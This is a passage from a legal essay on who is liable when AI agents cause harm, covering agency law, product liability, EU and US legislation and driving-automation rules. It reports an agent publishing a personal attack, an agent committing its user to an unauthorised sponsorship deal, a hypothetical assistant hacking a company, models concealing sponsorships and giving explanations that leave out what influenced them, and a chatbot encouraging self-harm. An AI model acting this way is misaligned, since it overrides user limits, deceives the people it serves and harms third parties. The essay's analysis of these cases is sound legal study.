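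British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate. The decision therefore rests on the airline's own negligence, not on vicarious liability for a chatbot's wrong. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts.

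Derek Mobley is using agency law against a software supplier in *Mobley v Workday*. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, allowed the main discrimination claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that employers use to do their own sorting.

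In *Mobley* the alleged agent is a company, which can own assets and defend a lawsuit, so the court did not need to treat software as a legal agent. American discrimination statutes also define employers to include their agents, which gives rejected applicants a direct claim against the agent that victims of other wrongs may not have. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

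Under Lin's distinction, which comes close to an autonomy threshold, a supplier becomes an agent when its product takes over a decision that the customer would otherwise make. The supplier's status depends on which job the customer handed over, not on how sophisticated the software is.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao's framework also starts from what the human delegated. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people acting together have interlocking plans, in which each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does. Yao does not think AI agents have such intentions, but they behave as if they did, and users rely on them accordingly. Harm therefore tends to occur where the agent's actions diverge from the user's plan.

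The framework has three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning has two forms, depending on whether the human or the AI gives the instructions.

| Interaction | Example | Nearest legal doctrine | Where liability tends to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person uses a search engine and decides what to do with each result | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
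| Collaborative planning: the human sets the goal and the agent picks the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | Companies that failed to constrain the agent; partly the user, if they knowingly gave it blanket authority |
| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and the human acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, unless the system presented its output with false certainty |
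| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot shifts, unprompted, towards encouraging self-harm | Frolic, then strict product liability | The developer |

A court would classify the step that caused harm, not the whole incident. It would search the agent's logs for a goal set by a human and a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls linking that goal to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent got confirmation before any high-risk act, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders. An unauthorised step still counts as collaboration if it was a means to the user's goal. It counts as drift if the chain is broken or the agent pursued a new final aim that it never put to the user.

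One incident can therefore fall into several categories. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and did not review the post. Yao treats the original delegation as collaboration, the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift, and its publication as a step that should have required the operator's confirmation.

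In IMDA's hypothetical, an assistant hacks a cloud company to book Alice a class. Because every step served her goal, the sorting rule would count the hack as collaboration, the same category as an overpriced hotel booking. This strange result shows that whether an agent stayed on task is a poor guide to how far it went beyond what its user would accept.

The comparison with frolics is also incomplete, because the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee. An AI agent's "frolic" leaves the victim with nobody to sue under agency law, so Yao has to bring in product liability to reach the developer.

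Yao's test relies partly on the subgoals an agent states, but even a complete log of these can mislead. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. This matters less for tool calls, permissions and approvals, because the surrounding software can record them regardless of what the model writes.

From these cases Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which despite its name is a standard of care for developers. It has four requirements:

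- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- When it gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long or sensitive tasks, it periodically checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- Whoever controls the logs keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If records are missing, a court may draw conclusions against that party.

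Users could still choose an autonomous mode. An informed choice might increase their share of the blame, but it would not excuse every design. For example, Yao argues that permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing defamatory claims.

The standard lets a court check whether a confirmation step existed without judging the model's reasoning. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have such steps for technical risks, like running commands, and Yao wants them at legally important points as well. To comply, Heyneman's agent would have to recognise mid-chat that a friendly reply amounts to a $31,000 promise, which is harder than detecting a command. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the standard against court outcomes and that users may habitually approve everything.

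### Disagreement over whether agency law fits

Kolt thinks agency law is better at describing the problems of AI agents than at solving them. Like human agents, AI agents may know things their principals do not, may serve someone else's interests and have to interpret vague instructions. But the law controls human agents through rewards, supervision and penalties, and Kolt doubts that any of these will work well on software.

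Bonuses and fines do not motivate an AI agent, and training it to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, which incentives do not cure. Supervision is difficult because agents act quickly and in large numbers, and constant human checking defeats the purpose of delegating. Kolt therefore proposes remedies aimed mostly at people and companies: better records of what agents do, more access for outside auditors, and liability for those who design, deploy and use agents.

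Desai and Riedl agree that penalties do not discipline software, but they are much less worried because designers can build limits into software, whereas a human agent could ignore them. Programs also interact through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only requests in a set form, so an agent cannot buy anything through one unless the seller's system accepts the request.

In Desai and Riedl's example, a user called Marla asks an agent for the best record player under $500. The agent compares shops, recommends a $399 player and buys it only after she agrees. Her bank can alert her to any payment above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties. They argue that software can be made to tell a third party whom it represents and how far its authority extends.

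This is convincing for ordinary online shopping but less so for Davos, where the agent made its promise in conversation. A messaging API checks a message's format, not whether the sender can afford what it offers. Some agents also do not need a seller's API. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used websites by typing, clicking and scrolling as a person would.

Lee (2025) writes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market an agent keep a largely hidden influence over it while it supposedly acts for the user. Good interfaces do not remove this problem. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals" and argues that agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with their part in a transaction.

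Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A human broker who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. Desai and Riedl accept that computer science has largely overlooked this duty, and want developers to train models to respect it. But this solution relies on the companies whose interests conflict with the user's.

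Cheong and colleagues go further than Lee, who would adapt agency law to these companies, and argue that today's AI agents cannot meet the basic duties of agency law. An agent may miss a lawful instruction, obey an unlawful one, or fail to distinguish its user from an impostor. It often cannot estimate a job's cost in advance, since the computing used on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs. Cheong and colleagues would rely more on statutes that give each company in the chain separate duties, along with strict liability for certain harms and rules that shift the burden of proof to whoever holds the evidence.

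These criticisms are more serious for the law on wrongs than for the law on contracts. A court can decide whether the Davos deal binds Heyneman by looking at what he and the businessman said and reasonably believed, without settling what kind of thing the software is. In a claim of vicarious liability, the court has to settle that question.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would presumably fail under this law if the chatbot was sophisticated enough to count as AI.

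AB 316 defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy, so its ban applies to a drafting assistant as much as to an agent that works unsupervised for a week. The law can avoid the problems of grading agents only because it removes an excuse and does not impose a new duty. A claimant still has to establish a basis for liability, such as negligence or a defective product. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

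Under AB 316, a developer can still blame the user's instructions, and the user can still blame the developer's training, because neither would be blaming the AI. It is also unclear whether the law would affect a claim for the Davos sponsorship money, because Heyneman would argue that he never authorised the deal, not that software caused an injury by itself.

AB 316 also fits awkwardly with the idea of a software frolic. Suppose a user's agent publishes a libel. AB 316 bars the user from escaping liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But the user might argue that publishing anything was outside the job they gave the agent, so they are not vicariously liable in the first place. Scope of employment is normally something the claimant has to prove, not a defence. California's courts would have to decide whether this is a legitimate argument about the limits of the job or the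 barred autonomy argument in different words.

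## How product liability treats an agent's autonomy

A product liability claim does not require deciding whether an agent stayed within its job. The victim sues the software's maker over a defect in the software and does not need a contract with the maker. Liability is strict in principle, but the victim must still prove the defect, and whether an agent was defective may depend mainly on how much its maker let it do alone.

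### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another summary by the American Law Institute, which recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. The maker is liable however carefully it ran the factory.
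- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Manufacturing defects are an awkward fit for software, because customers normally all run the same code. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, but argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, who would not have to propose a better design. However, it is unclear what a court would compare the data with, since there is rarely a specification for what a model should have been trained on.

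A clearer example is an agent that acts without approval even though its maker designed it to wait. The maker's own specification then supplies the standard for judging the agent. A maker could weaken the claim by promising less, as Tasklet does in its documentation, where it admits that approval for saved cards depends on the agent following instructions. The complaint would then be about the design, because the maker relied on the model to follow instructions when ordinary software could have blocked the payment.

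Warnings do little to protect the other people an agent deals with, who never see them. Warnings also do little for the user unless the agent has a setting that reduces the risk.

### Whether a missing approval step is a defect

Suppose Heyneman claimed that his agent was defective because nothing made it stop for approval before committing him to the Davos sponsorship. He would have little trouble showing that the risk was foreseeable, since software that negotiates can obviously make unauthorised promises, or that approval steps are feasible, since coding agents already have them.

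It is hard to choose which step should require human approval. Requiring it before payments would not have helped, because the agent promised the money in conversation. Requiring it before every message would have worked if Heyneman had read the messages, but it would also have ended the overnight negotiation that made the agent useful. Courts are reluctant to accept an alternative design that turns the product into a different one, such as a fixed roof on a convertible.

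A narrower step would stop only messages that commit the user to something. This would preserve nearly all the agent's autonomy, but the software would have to recognise commitments in ordinary prose. Heyneman would probably need an expert to testify that this check was practical and reliable enough when he used the agent.

A simpler alternative is a fixed line in every message stating that the assistant cannot agree to payments without its user's written confirmation. This requires no judgement from the model, and the organisers could hardly have relied on a promise that came with such a statement. This may be Heyneman's best argument, even though the line does not lower the agent's autonomy.

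The claim would be easier against the maker of the bug-fixing agent, because releasing code to customers is a definite event that ordinary software can block until a programmer agrees. If the maker left out that block and a faulty release damaged someone's property, an approval step would be a strong candidate for the reasonable alternative design. So a lower level of autonomy can be the safer design, but the claimant has to identify a particular step, because arguing that an agent should have been at level 3 instead of level 4 would be too vague.

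Many makers let customers switch off approval. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a reversing school bus had hit a driver in a bus company's yard. The company had decided not to buy the manufacturer's optional reversing alarm. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of its own use.

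A software company that lets a coding agent release fixes unsupervised fits this description fairly well, but a consumer who clicks "always allow" on a general-purpose assistant does not, because they can't know what the assistant will later try to do. Yao thinks an informed and specific choice of autonomous mode might support a defence that the user accepted the risk. In the bus case, the injured driver's claim over the missing alarm failed even though she had not chosen to do without it. A deployer's choice may therefore relieve the maker of liability even when someone else gets hurt.

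Even if Heyneman proved a defect, he would probably not recover his money in most states. Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law and a few other claims.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

None of this applies unless the court accepts that software is a product. The leading early decision on AI came after a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had begun using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app's design was manipulative and that it "misrepresents itself as a real person", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The company argued, among other things, that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good,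 according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed the product claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction favours claims about an agent's autonomy, because whether software pauses before acting is a feature of the app, not an idea it expresses. In a case like Heyneman's, the maker might argue that the words of a message caused the harm, but the plaintiff's complaint would be that the software sent them without a check.

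Garcia also sued Google over its part in the technology. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses one of her theories, that a company whose language model is built into a larger system can be liable as a component maker. Conway let claims against Google continue too. For agents, the component theory would let a victim sue the model developer, not just the system provider.

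The ruling is weaker than some headlines suggested. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Florida's courts also judge designs mainly by what consumers expect, without requiring proof of a reasonable alternative design. The case therefore did not test whether a missing safeguard can meet the stricter standard, which does require that proof. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable over its driver-assistance software.

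Commentators disagree about what will follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as part of a wider move by courts, beginning with social media, towards judging software by its function and design. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give claimants "false hope". In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing partly that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

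### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would establish that AI systems are products under federal law. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a defective condition would be strict, meaning that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless.

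A victim claiming careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The wording leaves some doubt whether this requirement also applies to strict liability claims. If it does not, a victim could challenge an agent's autonomy under strict liability without proposing a better design.

The bill has no autonomy threshold and covers software that merely facilitates a recommendation as well as software that acts. But its definition of "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not argue that an agent's surprising plan fell outside the design. The definition also includes the choice of training data, which conflicts with Herbosch's proposal to treat bad data as a manufacturing defect.

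Two other provisions would matter for agents. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, which would cover losses like Heyneman's. A developer that promised its agent would always ask before paying would be liable for harm caused by a failure to ask, even without proof of any other defect.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. It gained a few cosponsors in March, including Peter Welch and Angus King (PolicyRisk). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Hawley has since introduced a narrower bill with Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

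### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must have national laws implementing it in force by the same date. If a state is late, victims there normally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

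The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, specify that this includes software supplied through the cloud and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for the software's defects.

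A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though an example of one would be useful evidence. An improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a maker can add an approval step without admitting a defect.

The court considers how the maker presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. A company that advertises its agent as safe to leave running overnight can therefore expect to be held to a higher standard. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration, which might cover a user who approves requests without reading them. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude liability to the victim. In IMDA's hypothetical,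 Company Y's term about "unexpected actions" would not defeat a claim under the Directive.

The court must also consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This is the nearest the European Union comes to a rule about autonomy, and it differs sharply from the rule on frolics, which can end an employer's liability. The victim must still prove a defect, so manufacturers are not liable for every harm caused by unexpected behaviour.

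### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The provider of a hosted agent can update it at any time, so it will rarely have the defence. If the provider switches to a new model and the agent starts skipping confirmations, the provider is responsible for the change.

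The model developer is probably the manufacturer of a component. A victim can sue both the model developer and the system provider if a defect in the model made the agent defective, but only the system provider if the fault lies in the design of the whole agent. A missing approval step would therefore usually be the system provider's responsibility alone. A model's general tendency to ignore instructions could make both companies liable, and the victim could then collect full compensation from either.

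A small system provider might have to pay compensation first and then try to recover the money from a much larger model developer. European Union law lets a small software company that supplies a component agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. This protects small component suppliers, but in the agent business the component is often a model supplied by the larger company.

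### Evidence and unknown defects

If a victim presents a plausible claim under the Directive, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The recitals extend this duty to documents that the defendant has to compile to comply with the order. A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help a victim facing a log of several thousand tool calls.

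The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes a rule that the product must keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that erases a whole disk when asked to tidy one folder might qualify, but one that negotiates a bad deal probably would not.

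If the victim proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the recitals, the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions should be particularly useful in cases involving highly autonomous agents, because the agent may have chosen dozens of steps between the user's request and the damage.

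Manufacturers also have a development-risk defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. An agent stays under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer keeps updating it, so new research can defeat the defence long after launch.

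The defence might succeed for a novel failure of a model, but it should not succeed just because nobody could predict the particular harmful action. Developers already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and anyone who examines an agent's design can see if it lacks an enforced approval step. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or adopt new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

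### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also covers the resulting financial losses, such as lost income after an injury. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination alone cannot ground a claim.

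The table applies these rules to several losses and compares them with the AI LEAD Act as introduced. It assumes the victim can prove a defect and causation.

| Loss | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heyneman pays nearly €4,000 to attend Davos | No: purely financial | Yes: financial injury |
| Thieves use documents leaked in the hack for Alice's class | No: a leak does not destroy data, and the loss is financial | Yes: financial injury |
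| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovery, but there may be no loss if a free backup exists | Probably, as property damage or distress |
| An agent deletes a company's accounts | No: the victim is a company and the data are professional | Doubtful: private claims are for individuals |
| A coding agent publishes a personal attack | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes: reputational injury |
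| A companion chatbot causes a user's suicide | Yes | Yes |

Heyneman would therefore have no claim under the Directive, even if his agent was badly designed and the case arose in Europe. The outcome is more troubling in IMDA's hypothetical, where the agent breaks into a cloud company's servers. That agent departs much further from its instructions than one that deletes photographs, but neither the company nor the customers whose identities thieves stole could claim under the Directive. Coverage depends on what was damaged and who owned it, regardless of how far the agent departed from its instructions.

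The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to prove causation, including in some claims against deployers. It would also have covered any losses that national law already compensated, which could have included financial losses in some countries. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses must still rely on contract law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

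### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

An organisation that only uses someone else's agent is not liable under the Directive, however much autonomy it gives the agent. It may count as a manufacturer, and can then be liable, if it puts its own name on the product, as many businesses do with customer-service software, or builds an agent for its own use.

A deployer can also become the manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, European Union law requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing hazard or increase the risk.

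Switching on an autonomous mode that the provider offers would rarely meet this test. The provider presumably foresaw the change and agreed to it, so it would remain liable for any defect. The result could be different if a deployer wrote a script that automatically approved every request, or connected a drafting assistant to its payment system against the provider's instructions. The deployer would then probably be the manufacturer of the modified agent, but could escape liability by proving that the defect related to a part it had not affected.

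This gives providers a reason not to look closely at how customers might reconfigure their agents. A provider that does so and records the possibilities in its risk assessment may keep liability that a less careful provider would pass to the deployer. Courts can limit this problem by treating an obvious omission from the assessment as a sign that the original design was defective, since they already consider foreseeable use when judging whether a design is defective.

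The AI LEAD Act would similarly hold a deployer liable as a developer if it deliberately changed the system's purpose, function or design in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, or if it intentionally misused the system. A use the developer intended would count as neither a change nor misuse. The deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but could seek repayment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

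As an agent becomes more autonomous, product liability tends to concentrate on the system provider, because the user plays a smaller part in the harmful step and the provider usually decided that the agent could take that step alone. Under the Directive, a victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, but a third party's contribution cannot. A deployer that picks the most autonomous setting for an unsuitable job may have behaved worse than the provider. But if the provider offered that setting and the deployer changed nothing else, a victim suing the deployer will usually have to prove negligence.

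## How driving law ties liability to automation levels

Some legislators have set a degree of automation at which the person in a car's driver's seat stops being responsible for the driving, and have specified who becomes responsible instead. This settles part of the liability question before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court decides whether a product was defective only afterward.

### The SAE levels

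Lawyers and engineers mostly borrow their vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation.

The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier version of the standard, excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions the system was built for, which may cover types of road, weather and times of day. If the system fails or leaves that domain, someone or something must perform the "fallback", which means either taking over the driving or bringing the car to a low-risk state, such as a stop.

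| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who is the fallback | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | The driver, with help on either steering or speed | The driver | Usually limited conditions |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and responds | The driver | Usually limited conditions |
| 3 | The system | The user, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
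| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a human driver could manage |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most to the law. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance in a motorway traffic jam while the driver keeps watching. A level 3 system could look identical from the driver's seat, but the driver could stop watching. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that the level describes the roles the design gives the driver and the system, so a driver who looks away from a level 2 system does not turn it into level 3.

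Levels also apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles, so the same car might operate at level 3 on a motorway and level 2 in town. This avoids a problem with general autonomy scales for AI agents, which tend to give a whole system one grade.

An early SAE summary, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Legislators have good reason to heed this, because under SAE's standard the manufacturer determines its system's level and operating domain. If liability depended on the level alone, a company could keep drivers responsible for a very capable system by designating it level 2.

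### The UK's transfer of responsibility

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A car whose driver has to watch the road therefore fails the test, however well it drives. The threshold is roughly between SAE levels 2 and 3.

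The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The Secretary of State authorises a vehicle for particular features. Each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the feature passes the test, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a person on board who can take over. If a vehicle has several authorised features, it must be possible to tell which one was on at any moment.

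Every authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its identity. It may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test in any place or circumstance the authorisation covers.

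The Automated Vehicles Act calls the person who could take over the "user-in-charge". While the feature is on, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, the police cannot prosecute the person behind the wheel. The immunity does not extend to the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still commit an offence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, badly parked cars that the user has left, or users who tamper with the equipment to run the feature outside its authorised conditions.

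The immunity can also end through a "transition demand", in which the vehicle tells the user to take control by the end of a set period. The government must set requirements for this handover, so far as reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be in charge, including a person with a disability, must be able to perceive the demand.
- The user must have long enough to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime.
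- The vehicle must give a further alert when the period ends.
- If the user still has not taken over, the vehicle must deal with that safely.

A user who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period ends. But if the vehicle then breaches the last requirement, say by continuing blindly into a junction, the user keeps the immunity for any resulting offence. The company's responsibility therefore doesn't end with a missed handover, and it has to design for a user who fails to respond.

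Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. The Act allows the government to license operators for these journeys, who would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. The self-driving entity would be responsible for how the vehicle drives and the operator for overseeing the trip, much as a system provider and a deployer might divide responsibility for an AI agent.

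The immunity covers only criminal offences. For civil claims, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay people harmed when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the government will also be able to issue redress notices against companies that breach their regulatory duties, even where road users have suffered only "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

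The main scheme is not yet fully operating. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and much of the detail depends on further regulations. The government's target for implementation is 2027, according to Carrilho's summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026. There are therefore no court cases yet to show how well the immunity works.

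### Germany's different division

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow systems at roughly level 3. The driver may turn away from the traffic but has to stay alert enough to take over. They must take over immediately if the system signals them to, or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. If heavy snow starts to fall and the system wrongly keeps driving without a warning, a German driver may be at fault for failing to react, while a British user-in-charge would generally keep the immunity until the car issued a demand to take over.

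A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must arrange this supervision, and the manufacturer has separate duties such as assessing risks and securing the vehicle against attack.

Automation has changed compensation less in Germany, because a vehicle's keeper was already strictly liable for injuries and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, and has to insure against them. The legislature kept that rule and doubled the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million where an automated driving function causes the harm. Victims can therefore claim against the keeper without showing the car's automation level, which mainly determines what the human in the vehicle has to do.

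### Benavides v Tesla

Under both countries' rules, the driver of a level 2 car is responsible for watching the road. American drivers have the same duty, but it did not protect Tesla from liability in *Benavides v Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system that could steer and control speed. Judge Beth Bloom, of the federal court in Miami, summarised the evidence in her pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but neither warned him about them nor braked. It ran through the junction and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing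 beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

McGee admitted that driving safely was his job and that he had known Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. But he also testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let him use it elsewhere.

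Tesla also had records of McGee's inattention. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot shut off, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash.

Tesla argued that at level 2 the driver decides when and where it is appropriate to use the system, as SAE's definition says. It asked Bloom to rule that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused because an injury can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's responsibility for driving did not necessarily make him solely responsible for the collision. There was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that allowing its use outside its operating domain was unreasonably dangerous.

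In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate case.

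It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver found 67% responsible would recover nothing from the manufacturer in most states. By analogy, an AI agent's maker might avoid paying a careless user but still have to pay a third party harmed by the same failure.

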